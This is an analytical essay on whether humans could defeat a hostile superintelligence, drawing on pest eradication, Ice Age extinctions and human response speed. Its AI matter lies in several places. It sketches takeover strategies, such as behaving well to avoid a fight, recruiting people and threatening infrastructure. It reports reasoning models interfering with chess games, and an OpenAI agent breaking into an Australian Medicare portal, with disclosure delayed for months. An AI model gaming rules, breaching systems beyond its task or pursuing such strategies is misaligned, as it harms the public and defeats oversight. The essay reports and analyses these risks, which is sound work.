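Commercial pressure has not made pauses impossible. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had paused some training too, although both companies were preparing to go public. They had disagreed in mid-August, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

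The heads of both companies have since called for a slowdown. TechSpot reports that their agreement helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since agreements between rivals are generally suspect under competition law. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that controlling the pace of development will take joint action by the leading developers, as well as government measures that change incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier. If so, the world in late 2026 has shown that it can manage a short pause by one company, but not yet a general one.

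### The same options for the AI

People who expect a superintelligence to win reply that both sides could use options that a game doesn't allow. An AI could avoid a fight by behaving well, recruit people with money or promises, and threaten to damage essential infrastructure. It could also persuade some governments that a ban would only help their rivals.

AI models do not always stay within the rules of a game, even when people intend them to. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found that some reasoning models that were losing at chess interfered with the game instead of playing on. This offers the sceptics some comfort, because the models were the weaker side and went outside the rules to make up for their lack of skill. People might do the same against a superintelligence. But an AI that people caught early, while it had few resources, would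 also be the weaker side and have the same reason to look for a way round the rules.

Computer security is an open contest in which both sides gain from the same ability. A model that is good at finding security holes can help a company repair them or help an attacker break in. OpenAI believes that defenders now have a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage", which they should use to repair weaknesses before such abilities become widely available. It also has its strongest models repeatedly attack the barriers around its training systems. This is a sensible use of the developer's access, but it would become dangerous if the models stopped reporting everything they found.

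### Games without instructions

Sceptics might still hope that an AI would be helpless outside the rules it had practised under. Stockfish cannot play draughts or negotiate. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a good test of this idea. It consists of small, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what each action does, how the game works and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Human testers could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%.

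By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The claim that AI is helpless under unfamiliar rules was reasonable in March but is now false. The gap between the two scores also shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it, so people who test a model in one setup may underestimate what it could do in another.

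The games are still much simpler than a war or an election. Nothing in them changes while the player thinks, and no opponent tries to mislead the player or change the rules. Developers also had eight months to train models on similar games, so some of the improvement may not carry over to rules that are unfamiliar in other ways. A model that can work out a new puzzle might still be bad at keeping a coalition of governments together, which takes months and depends on trust.

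### Resources or search

The disagreement is now about which side gains more from the extra options. Sceptics think the side with more resources does, because most options require soldiers, money, factories or legal authority, and people start with nearly all of these. MIRI expects the side that is better at searching for options to gain more, because a side cannot use an option it has not thought of.

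A simple example shows how both could be right. Suppose there are 100 possible ways to gain control of some important system. People have the resources for 90% of them but have thought of only 20%, while an AI has thought of 80% but has the resources for only 10%. If the two percentages are independent for each side, people can use 18 options and the AI can use eight. If the world were twice as open, with 200 possible ways, the numbers would be 36 and 16, so people would keep the same proportional lead.

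However, counting options is misleading if the AI needs only one success. If people are no better than chance at thinking of the AI's usable options, they will have overlooked about six of those eight, or 13 of the 16 in the more open world. If each overlooked option gave the AI an independent 10% chance of success, doubling the number of possibilities would raise its overall chance from about 49% to 74%. But people might also need only one success, if they acted first. An AI that had foreseen every way people could cut off its electricity would still lose if it could not stop them.

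The percentages would also change during a conflict. An AI that is good at searching could first look for ways to get money, computers and human helpers, and each would let it carry out more of its other ideas. People who noticed this could use their greater resources to cut it off. The sceptics' case therefore depends on people acting while they still control most of what the AI would need, and MIRI's on the AI finding a way to get enough of it first.

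## Animals that survive human attempts to remove them, and animals that do not

People have far more resources than any other animal and are far better at searching for ways to use them. If such a lead always made adaptation useless, people could get rid of any species they wanted. A reader of the online magazine The Argument raised this objection in the comments on its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reader's main example was *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. People would gain enormously from its extinction but are nowhere near achieving it, and much the same is true of rats, pigeons and poison ivy. The reader concluded that equally large gaps in intelligence can differ greatly in how much they matter, so the argument about AI needs more than a general statement about intelligence.

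Whether an attempt to remove an animal has failed depends partly on whether the goal was eradication or suppression. Eradication means removing every member of a population from an area, while suppression means only keeping the number down. A species can survive every eradication attempt and still lose most of its members.

### Emus before and after 1932

In 1932 about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat-growing district around Campion in Western Australia. They ate and trampled the crops and left gaps in the fences that let rabbits in. Many of the farmers were First World War veterans who knew how effective machine guns were, and they asked the defence minister to lend them some. He sent Major Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

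On 4 November the soldiers lay in wait near a dam as more than 1,000 emus approached. They held their fire until the birds were close, but the gun jammed after killing 12 and the rest scattered. The soldiers later mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck could not catch up with the birds and shook so much that the gunner never fired. After six days they had used 2,500 rounds, and estimates of the number of emus killed ranged from 50 to 500. The minister withdrew the soldiers after unflattering newspaper reports, then sent them back a few days later when the farmers asked again. By early December they were killing about 100 birds a week.

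Meredith reported 986 confirmed kills with 9,860 rounds. That is exactly ten rounds per bird, which is suspiciously neat, and one historian thinks the kill count is probably far too high. Even if the count is right, the soldiers killed only about 5% of the emus.

The emus probably learned little about machine guns in a month, although army observers thought that each group had its own lookout, and an ornithologist joked that the emu command had ordered guerrilla tactics. Emus run from danger anyway, and three men with two guns were poorly equipped to kill birds spread over a wide plain.

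The government refused later requests for soldiers and instead kept paying hunters a bounty for each dead emu, under a system that dated from 1923. In six months of 1934, hunters claimed 57,034 bounties, almost 58 times Meredith's total. Farmers also built fences to keep the birds out. The hunters were no more intelligent than the soldiers, but the bounty gave anyone with a rifle a reason to join in.

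Mainland emus survived the bounties too, and they are still common. Early in the nineteenth century, hunters and settlers wiped out the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island within a few decades of arriving. The Tasmanian emu, which had a much larger population, was gone by about 1865. As far as anyone knows, nobody set out to exterminate the island emus, and the people who hunted them had far simpler weapons than Lewis guns. But the birds could not leave the islands, and no others could arrive to replace them.

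### Rabbits and three viruses

Australia had about 600 million rabbits by 1950, according to *Rabbit Biocontrol*, a page from CSIRO, the national science agency. That year scientists released the myxoma virus, which is mostly harmless to its natural host, a South American rabbit, but deadly to European ones. The first strain killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Mosquitoes spread the virus, and rabbit numbers fell by more than 90%.

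The scientists chose which virus to release but could not control how it evolved. Slightly milder strains became dominant within two years, even though people kept releasing the original, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Rabbits infected with a milder strain took longer to die, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from the rabbits' skin. These strains still killed at least 90% of infected rabbits. Later strains killed between 60% and 95%, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*.

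The rabbits evolved as well. In 1961 the original virus killed only 71% of rabbits collected from one district in Victoria, so survival had risen from about 0.2% to 29%. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, placed the viruses and rabbits from 37 such trials on a single scale and found that resistance rose by about 2.4 standard deviations in the first ten years. An increase of that size cuts the share of rabbits a virus kills from 99% to about half.

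Resistance then hardly changed for a decade or more. It began to rise again around the time people introduced European rabbit fleas, which spread the virus in places and seasons where mosquitoes did not. Rabbit numbers crashed in the early 1950s, partly recovered, fell again after the fleas arrived and then recovered again. Some virus strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had, by making their immune systems collapse. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways* interprets this as the virus adapting to the rabbits' resistance, a change that suited Australian farmers but that no one had designed.

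The second virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, escaped in October 1995 from Wardang Island, off South Australia, where scientists were testing it, and spread across the country within a year. Rabbit numbers again fell by more than 90% at first. Later monitoring found average reductions of 67% in drier areas and only 28% in wetter ones, according to *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains*.

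A new type of this virus then reached Australia and cut rabbit numbers by an average of 60% between 2014 and 2018 at 18 monitored sites. *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia* reports that numbers were still down by 64% in 2022 at the six sites where monitoring continued. The new type had largely displaced the one that escaped in 1995, and fewer than 3% of adult rabbits there still had antibodies to the older type.

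Smith (2026) reports in *Feral rabbit numbers are booming, so do myxomatosis and calicivirus still work* that Australia now has an estimated 200 million rabbits, and that their numbers are rising after several good breeding years. The national coordinator for rabbit management told Smith that the country ideally needs a new biological control every 10 to 15 years. In July 2026 the Australian Government announced a A$4 million search for new virus variants in *New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol*. A CSIRO scientist says in the announcement that the aim is to keep rabbits "suppressed below damaging levels".

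By that standard, the viruses have worked fairly well, although the rabbits have survived three epidemics. Rabbits cost Australian farmers about A$200 million a year, compared with nearly A$2 billion before biological control, according to CSIRO's *Rabbit Control*.

The same diseases also reached Spain, where people want more rabbits for hunting and as food for the rare Iberian lynx. Rabbit numbers there fell by about 53% after the first outbreak of haemorrhagic disease, according to *Comparison of the Impact between Classical and Novel Strains*. A weapon that spreads by itself can save its user a lot of work, but the user cannot easily control how far it spreads.

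### One rat and a thousand islands

The ecologist James Russell and his colleagues released a single male rat on Motuhoropapa, a small uninhabited island in New Zealand, to find out how hard it would be to catch the first rat to arrive. Rats had reinvaded the island group six times between 1981 and 2002. The researchers tracked the rat by radio collar for four weeks and then tried to catch it.

The researchers used traps, poison and trained dogs. *Supplementary Methods*, published with the results, describes a ring of traps around the rat's den, baited with salmon and salami. The researchers handled these traps through plastic to keep human scent off them. After ten weeks they lost the radio signal. Droppings containing the rat's DNA then turned up on Otata, an island 400 metres away. Its swim there was the longest across open sea then recorded for a rat. The rat entered a trap baited with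 fresh penguin meat 18 weeks after its release, according to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005).

The rat could evade the researchers without understanding what they were doing. *Early Detection and Eradication of Invading Rats* (Russell, Clout and Towns, 2007) explains that methods that clear a dense population may fail against a lone animal. An invading rat roams widely and may come across many traps without entering any, because rats tend to avoid unfamiliar objects. A dense grid of bait stations can make this wariness worse.

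The researchers learned from their failures and released more rats, one at a time, on several islands. *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats* (Russell, Beaven and colleagues, 2008) reports that only half were caught within two weeks, but that permanent systems combining several kinds of trap and detector eventually found most of them. Where these systems covered an entire island, they intercepted almost every rat. This supports MIRI's claim that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. It also shows how much people relied on being able to try again, since each rat that got away only delayed them.

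People do much better against whole populations on islands. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, collected records of 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced animals from 998 islands since 1872. They give a success rate of 88%, which leaves out 167 attempts after which the animals came back. Counting those as failures gives 78%:

| Animals | Successes | Failures | Later reinvasions | Success rate | Rate if reinvasions count as failures |
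|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Rabbits and hares | 74 | 7 | 1 | 91% | 90% |
| Goats, deer and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 4 | 92% | 90% |
| All animals | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

Rabbits have survived every attempt to control them on the Australian mainland, but about nine in ten attempts to eradicate them from islands succeed. The animal is the same, so the size of the area and the sea around it must account for much of the difference.

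These rates probably make eradication look easier than it is. Conservationists choose islands where they expect to succeed, and Spatz and colleagues note that people often don't report failures. Half of the islands cleared of rats were no larger than about 10 hectares. The success rate was lower on inhabited islands, at 82%.

On the much larger island of South Georgia, a mountainous British territory near Antarctica, rats that had arrived with sealers and whalers were eating the eggs and chicks of seabirds. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopter crews spread about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait over more than 1,000 square kilometres, at a cost of roughly £10 million. Glaciers that rats could not cross divided the island into sections, so the crews could clear one section at a time. They accepted that the bait would kill some native birds. In 2018, after a search with dogs found no sign of rats, the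 project's leaders declared the island clear.

No city has done anything similar. New York probably has two or three million rats. In 2023 it appointed an official to lead its campaign against them, and it has since made businesses and smaller residential buildings put their rubbish out in bins instead of bags. Taking away food reduces rat numbers but does not remove the last ones, and rats from nearby blocks or arriving ships can replace any that die. Similarly, James Russell and his colleagues conclude that rats swim to some islands very close to shore so often that people can only keep their numbers down.

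### Coyotes, wolves and mosquitoes

People can remove even an animal that is widespread on a continent, as they did with wolves in most of the United States. Ranchers, hunters and government trappers killed them with guns, traps and poison, and by the 1960s almost none remained in the country outside Alaska and northern Minnesota.

The same people used the same methods against coyotes. Government hunters still kill tens of thousands of coyotes a year, and private hunters kill many more. Yet coyotes, which once lived mainly on the western plains and in the deserts, have spread to every state except Hawaii. They are smaller than wolves, breed faster, eat almost anything and can live in suburbs largely unnoticed. When hunters reduce their numbers, the remaining coyotes have more food, and more of their pups survive. The disappearance of wolves also helped, because wolves kill coyotes.

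Coyotes are not obviously more intelligent than wolves, and hunters had the same advantage over both in skill and equipment. The gap in capability therefore does not explain why wolves nearly disappeared while coyotes spread. The coyote's advantages were its diet, size and rate of breeding, none of which it developed in response to American ranchers.

People have a strong reason to want malaria mosquitoes gone, since malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa. Health workers have distributed billions of insecticide-treated bed nets, which have saved millions of lives, but many mosquito populations have evolved resistance to the usual insecticides. Manufacturers responded by adding other chemicals to the nets.

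People have eradicated one of these mosquitoes from part of a continent. African malaria mosquitoes reached Brazil around 1930 and caused a terrible epidemic there in 1938. Thousands of workers treated houses and breeding pools across the infested region, and by the end of 1940 they had eliminated the mosquitoes. The mosquitoes occupied only a small part of South America, and the ocean kept others from arriving. Nobody has tried anything comparable across all of tropical Africa, where the mosquitoes live in dozens of countries.

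### Passenger pigeons and gorillas

Passenger pigeons were probably once the most numerous birds in North America, with a population of several billion. They nested in colonies that could stretch for many kilometres. The size of the colonies protected them, because hawks and other predators could eat only a tiny share of the birds before the nesting season ended.

Passenger pigeons could not protect themselves from hunters with telegraphs and railways. In the second half of the nineteenth century, professional hunters could learn by telegraph where a colony was nesting, travel there by train and send barrels of dead birds to city markets. Farmers and loggers were also clearing the forests where the pigeons fed. A pair usually raised a single chick at a time, so losing a season's nests did lasting damage. The last passenger pigeon died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914.

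The hunters wanted to keep selling pigeons, so they had no reason to want them extinct. But no one owned the flocks, so a hunter who spared some birds only left them for somebody else. The pigeons' defence had worked for thousands of years, but it became a weakness when a new kind of predator could find a colony from hundreds of kilometres away.

Gorillas are in a similar position today, although far more people are trying to help them. The western lowland gorilla is the most numerous, at roughly 300,000, but its numbers have been falling by an estimated 2.7% a year, which would halve them in about 25 years. Hunters kill gorillas for meat, people clear the forest, and the Ebola virus has killed thousands. Fewer than 10,000 eastern lowland gorillas remain, and only about 300 Cross River gorillas, which live on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon.

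Mountain gorillas are the exception. In the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, their number fell to about 250 in 1981 and rose to just over 600 by 2016. Including the other population, in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest, there are now more than 1,000. Rangers guard them, vets treat the injured ones, and tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 each to spend an hour with them. Their numbers rose because enough people came to want them alive, while the gorillas themselves did little differently. This is what Bostrom meant by saying that their fate depends on humans.

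### Area, breeding and value

The table below compares these cases.

| Animal and place | Area | Breeding | What people wanted | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emus, mainland Australia | Continent | Moderate | Fewer in wheat districts | Bounties, fences and a small army campaign | Still common |
| Emus, Australian islands | Islands | Moderate | Meat and land | Hunted them without a plan | Extinct |
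| Rabbits, mainland Australia | Continent | Very fast | As few as possible | Viruses since 1950 | About a third of the 1950 number |
| Rats, islands | Mostly small islands | Very fast | None | Poisoned whole islands | Usually eradicated |
| Rats, cities | Connected to other populations | Very fast | None | Local poisoning, trapping and cleaning | Still common |
| Wolves, US outside Alaska | Half a continent | Moderate | None near livestock | Decades of hunting and poisoning | Nearly eradicated, later protected |
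| Coyotes, North America | Continent | Fast | Fewer near livestock | Decades of hunting and poisoning | Spread |
| Malaria mosquitoes, Africa | Continent | Very fast | None | Treated nets and houses | Still common |
| Passenger pigeons | Half a continent | Slow | Meat | Hunted them without a plan | Extinct |
| Gorillas | Scattered forests | Very slow | Meat and land, or tourism | Hunting and clearing, but also protection | Mostly declining |

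A small, isolated area is bad for the hunted animal however fast it breeds. On a continent, breeding rate matters much more. If a population would otherwise multiply by a factor g each year, hunters can make it shrink only if they kill a share of it greater than

1 − 1/g

A population that could double in a year can withstand losing half its members annually, and one that could grow tenfold, as rabbits might with plenty of food, can withstand losing 90%. The Virunga gorillas grew by about 2.5% a year under close protection. Hunters who killed more than about 2.4% of such a population each year would eventually eliminate it, even if they had no special skill and didn't know they were doing it.

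Being useful to people protects cattle and chickens as species, because farmers own them and keep enough alive to breed. It has also helped mountain gorillas since governments began earning money from tourists. It did not save passenger pigeons, and an animal that many people want but nobody looks after may be worse off than one that nobody wants.

Humans are as widespread as rats but breed about as slowly as gorillas. They live on every continent and most inhabitable islands, so an AI that wanted to kill all of them would have to reach a widely scattered population, as Australians do when they try to eradicate rabbits. But even the fastest-growing national populations have rarely increased by more than about 4% a year through births alone. Humans therefore could not recover from repeated losses as rabbits do, and would have to prevent those losses.

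### Whether pests survive only because removing them costs too much

People who use the gorilla analogy can answer that humans could eradicate rats and rabbits if they really wanted to, but that the benefit is not worth the money and damage. On this view, the survival of these pests is not evidence about the limits of intelligence.

There is a good deal of evidence that some animals survive because people put little effort into removing them. The Australian army sent three men against 20,000 emus. Australia is spending A$4 million on the first stage of its search for new rabbit viruses, about 2% of what rabbits cost its farmers every year, although Cooke and colleagues put the value of biological control at well over A$1 billion a year. When people have spent more, they have often succeeded, as on South Georgia and in Brazil. The Canadian province of Alberta, which is larger than France,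 has had no established rat population since the 1950s because inspectors patrol its eastern border and destroy any colony they find. They started before the rats had settled in, which made the job far cheaper.

Removing a pest often involves bigger obstacles than the cost of the bait. Clearing rats from Campbell Island, south of New Zealand, cost $220 a hectare, according to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute. At that price, a single bait drop over New Zealand's 27 million hectares would cost about $6 billion, or less than 2% of what the country produces in a year. But nobody would allow helicopters to scatter rat poison over Auckland, where children, dogs and farm animals might eat it. Landcare Research also points out that no single method reliably kills every possum, cat, rabbit or stoat, so hunters have to return and use other methods on the survivors.

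Biologists have wiped out laboratory cage populations of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* with a gene drive, a genetic change that almost all of an animal's offspring inherit. This one makes females sterile. Regulators have been cautious about releasing a gene drive in the wild, since it could cross borders and would be hard to recall. If it would work as well across Africa, these mosquitoes survive largely because people are careful. But nobody knows whether it would, and wild mosquitoes might evolve resistance to it, as they have to insecticides.

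Resistance is one of the things that raise the cost of removal, so the reply is weak in treating cost and resistance as alternatives. When rabbits evolved resistance to myxoma, Australians had to find fleas and then new viruses to get the same effect. The last members of a population are also much more expensive to remove than the first. Suppose there are a million rats on an island, and each round of poisoning costs $1 million and kills 90% of those left. If the rats do not breed between rounds, the first round costs about $1.11 for each rat it kills. The sixth round kills nine rats, at about $111,000 each, and leaves one alive.

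In practice the survivors would also breed between rounds, and they would probably be the rats that had avoided the bait. "Not worth the cost" can therefore mean that the animals' own behavior makes them too expensive to remove, even if they don't plan it. For example, the lone rat on Motuhoropapa avoided the researchers for months, even though they used everything they had to catch it.

The reply therefore explains the survival of emus and city rats quite well, but only partly explains that of Australian rabbits and African mosquitoes. If pests survive because people hold back, humans could count on surviving a hostile AI only if it held back too. People refuse to poison whole cities because other people live there, and they hesitate to release a gene drive because it might harm ecosystems they value. An AI that did not need clean water, crops or healthy forests would have fewer reasons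 for restraint. But while it still relied on human workers to run its power stations and chip factories, it would have to be careful about what else its weapons damaged.

A hostile AI might also be satisfied with suppressing humans rather than eliminating them. Australia still has hundreds of millions of rabbits, but people decide which virus to look for next and plan to keep releasing new ones as long as rabbits remain.

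## How the speed of adaptation decides the animal comparisons

When a virus stops controlling rabbits well, Australians can look for a new one, but the rabbits can respond only by evolving. This suggests that animals so often lose to people because they respond too slowly. On this view, intelligence matters in a conflict largely because it shortens response time. People can think of a countermeasure and tell others about it within days, while most animals have to wait for a useful mutation to spread. If this is right, a conflict between humans and an AI would depend less on which side was cleverer than on how quickly each could act and respond.

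### Answering in time

Adaptation helps only if the response time is shorter than the time the opponent needs for a decisive result, meaning one that the losing side cannot reverse. Since response time has three parts, the condition is

time to notice + time to find an answer + time to put it into use < time to a decisive result

At their current rate of decline, western lowland gorillas would fall from about 300,000 to 1,000 in about 210 years. A gorilla generation takes about 20 years, so they have roughly ten generations, perhaps about as many as rabbits needed to become much more resistant to the myxoma virus. Gorillas might just have time to evolve some resistance to a disease such as Ebola. But no mutation would protect their forest from logging, even with unlimited time, so slow adaptation explains only part of their problem.

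Rabbits had more time to adapt because they breed quickly. Even if the first myxoma strain had infected all 600 million rabbits and killed 99.8% of them, about 1.2 million would have survived. If their numbers then grew tenfold each year, the population would have recovered in less than three years.

Bacteria adapt faster still, with no intelligence. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million carries a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. About ten bacteria are resistant before the patient takes the first pill. If only one survives and its descendants double every hour, there will be a billion resistant bacteria after 30 hours. Researchers usually need more than ten years to bring a new antibiotic into use.

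Doctors can still beat a bacterial infection by using two drugs at once. If one bacterium in 100 million resists each drug, and the mutations are independent, only one in 10^16 resists both. An infection of a billion bacteria then has about one chance in ten million of containing a bacterium that resists both. Doctors began combining tuberculosis drugs around 1950, after many patients treated with streptomycin alone had developed resistant infections within months. A side that adapts quickly to any single threat can therefore still lose if it faces two at once.

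Human institutions vary widely in how fast they respond to threats. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, began exploiting the flaw. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, many of which had not installed the repair in the two months it had been available. That afternoon, within a few hours, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address he had found in the worm's code, which turned out to stop the worm from spreading. Since Hutchins and the health service's staff are all human, a difference in intelligence between species cannot explain why he responded faster.

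Responding in time also doesn't guarantee a win. Chess players do much better against an engine at classical speed than in blitz, but they still lose at some handicaps.

### Where the large animals died out

If animals lose because they adapt too slowly, those that had lived alongside humans for a long time should have survived better than those that met them suddenly. The extinctions of the last Ice Age offer a rough test. Fifty thousand years ago, the continents had more than 150 genera, or groups of closely related species, of animals heavier than 44 kilograms. By 10,000 years ago, at least 97 of them had gone, according to Barnosky, Koch and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents*. They counted the large mammals as follows, and a later version of the count appears in Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?*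 (2022):

| Continent | Genera lost | Genera that survived | Share lost | Share lost, later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 36 | 18% | 21% |
| Northern Eurasia | 9 | 16 | 36% | 35% |
| North America | 33 | 13 | 72% | 72% |
| South America | 50 | 10 | 83% | 83% |
| Australia | 14 | 2 | 88% | 88% |

The pattern fits the prediction well. Humans and their ancestors had hunted in Africa for far longer than anywhere else, and earlier human species had also lived in much of Eurasia. In Australia and the Americas, modern humans were the first humans of any kind the animals met. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) describe the same order of severity in a more recent review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. Worldwide, only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived.

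Researchers disagree about whether humans were the main cause of the extinctions. Barnosky and Koch's team concluded that humans contributed, but that in the Northern Hemisphere the timing and location of the extinctions depended on hunting combined with a changing climate. Svenning and colleagues find little support for a major role for climate. They argue that earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not selectively kill off large animals, and that the extinctions happened at very different times in different places. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom and colleagues, 2014) found that the history of human settlement alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between regions, while the best climate-only model accounted for 20%.

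The wider literature is much more evenly divided. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) classified 360 papers by the main cause they proposed. Of these, 23% attributed the extinctions to humans, 23% to climate and 20% to both, while a third named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favoured a human cause, and those in journals about the period's geology and climate favoured climate. Counting papers cannot settle the question, since many of them study a single region or species.

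Even if humans were mainly responsible for the extinctions, African animals may have survived for reasons other than adaptation. Svenning and colleagues treat adaptation as a hypothesis and say it is unclear what form it would have taken. Africa's most vulnerable species may simply have died out much earlier, as its largest tortoises did, leaving animals that could already cope with hunters. Diseases and parasites that had evolved alongside humans may also have kept their numbers down in Africa. Barnosky and colleagues point out that a long shared history with humans does not explain why Eurasia lost more than a third of its large mammals.

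The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that the animals adapted too slowly. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates from 659 fossil ages that the continent's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, although the two overlapped for less time in some regions. If a generation took 20 years, the animals had about 675 generations to adapt, far more than rabbits needed to evolve resistance to a virus.

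Slow breeding may explain more of the extinctions of large animals than inexperience with human hunters does. In a simulation of North America that Barnosky and colleagues describe, people hunted whatever they came across, and the model correctly predicted the fate of 34 of 41 species. Half of the extinctions took more than 895 years. By the end, the hunters got only about 30% of their calories from large animals, so plants and small game could feed them while the large animals became rarer. Hunting at such a low rate might give warier animals only a slight advantage, but it could still kill more animals than a slow-breeding species could replace.

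A slow-breeding species takes longer to adapt because its generations are long, and its low birth rate makes any given loss harder to recover from. Outside Africa, nearly all the slow-breeding species that survived are active at night or live in trees, mountains or deep forest. They were probably hard to hunt from the start, so they may not have needed to adapt.

### Moose that had forgotten wolves

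Animals can respond much faster when they can learn. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001), in *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey*, studied moose in places where bears and wolves were returning after a long absence. In Scandinavia, brown bears killed an unusually large number of adult moose that had no experience of them. Around Yellowstone, moose mothers that had lost calves to wolves became extremely sensitive to wolf howls.

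The researchers also played predator sounds and spread predator scents near moose in areas without predators. These moose were six times less likely to recognise the signs than Alaskan moose, which had always lived with predators. But Berger told the science writer Kate Wong that a Wyoming moose that lost even one calf might become as wary as an Alaskan one "within a single generation". He thought moose already had the mechanisms for avoiding predators.

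This is much faster than evolving resistance to a virus, and it depends on two favourable conditions. The moose had inherited defences from ancestors that lived with wolves, so they only needed to start using them. A mother that lost a calf could also survive to have another and guard it better.

Other moose seem not to have learned. *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation* reports that wolves in Scandinavia succeeded in a larger share of their hunts than wolves in North America. The success rate was no lower in territories where wolves had lived for up to 21 years, longer than most moose live. The study attributes the difference to weaker pressure from predators in Scandinavia and to how people there hunted moose during the twentieth century. An animal with time to learn may still not do so if attacks are too rare or if it is responding to a different hunter.

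Berger (2007) later suggested in *Carnivore Repatriation and Holarctic Prey* that people had exaggerated how vulnerable inexperienced prey are to returning predators. He also warned that his results might not apply to predators that are new to an area. The people who reached the Americas were new to the animals there, which had inherited no particular fear of spears or fire. An AI would be new to people in some respects, but it might use familiar methods that people already have defences against, such as bribery and fraud.

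### Human learning and machine speed

People's ability to learn from others supports the sceptics. A moose has to lose a calf before it fears wolves, but a person can learn from a stranger's loss on another continent. People can also prepare for threats nobody has met yet, as when they run fire drills in a new building. A mammoth population could do neither, so how quickly mammoths adapted is weak evidence of how quickly people would.

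However, people's speed matters only relative to their opponent's, and an AI might think far faster than they do. A fly has a tiny brain, but it usually escapes a human hand because it reacts more quickly. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes using a video to help people imagine being on the slow side. It is filmed from a train pulling into a station and slowed so much that the people on the platform seem frozen. Critch then asks viewers to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than humans. To such systems, people would seem almost as still as plants or rocks.

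Critch started using the comparison because people who heard a single story about an AI takeover would think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying. He tried it on about 30 people and showed about half of them the video. Those who watched it spent considerably longer thinking of ways for things to go wrong. This shows that the comparison is persuasive, but not whether it is accurate.

The factor of ten million comes from dividing a chip's billion cycles a second by the roughly 100 times a second that a brain cell can fire. At that ratio, a one-second pause in a conversation would last about 116 days for the AI. But a single thought takes many cycles, and several readers doubted that a whole AI system could run nearly ten million times faster than a brain. One of them thought that a hundred times faster was plausible and that most of the argument would still hold. People in the video look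 like statues, though another reader calculated from the camera's frame rate that it is slowed down only about 26 times.

A hundredfold difference would still be a severe handicap. As another reader put it, the slower side in a war or a business rivalry would get only four days to think each year. Keeping its plans secret might help, but it would still have little time to make them.

Speed can also substitute for good predictions, as it does when someone balances a broom. In the comments on Timothy Lee's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Understanding AI, a reader quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on fusion reactors. A reactor's hot gas behaves chaotically and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems hold it in place without being very sophisticated.

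One commenter on Critch's post preferred his comparison to the gorilla analogy because it assumes less about what kind of mind an AI would have. Another objected that Critch's comparison encourages people to picture an AI as a fast-thinking human, when it might understand the world quite differently. The objection is fair, but it does not weaken the argument about response time, since people would probably take longer to understand an unfamiliar opponent.

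### The Medicare delay

A break-in at an Australian government website shows how slow institutions can be to notice what an AI has done. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from another agency, it broke into the Medicare portal between about four and five in the morning. The main dates come from official documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

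| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has a written record of the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the incident | About 19 September | 92 |

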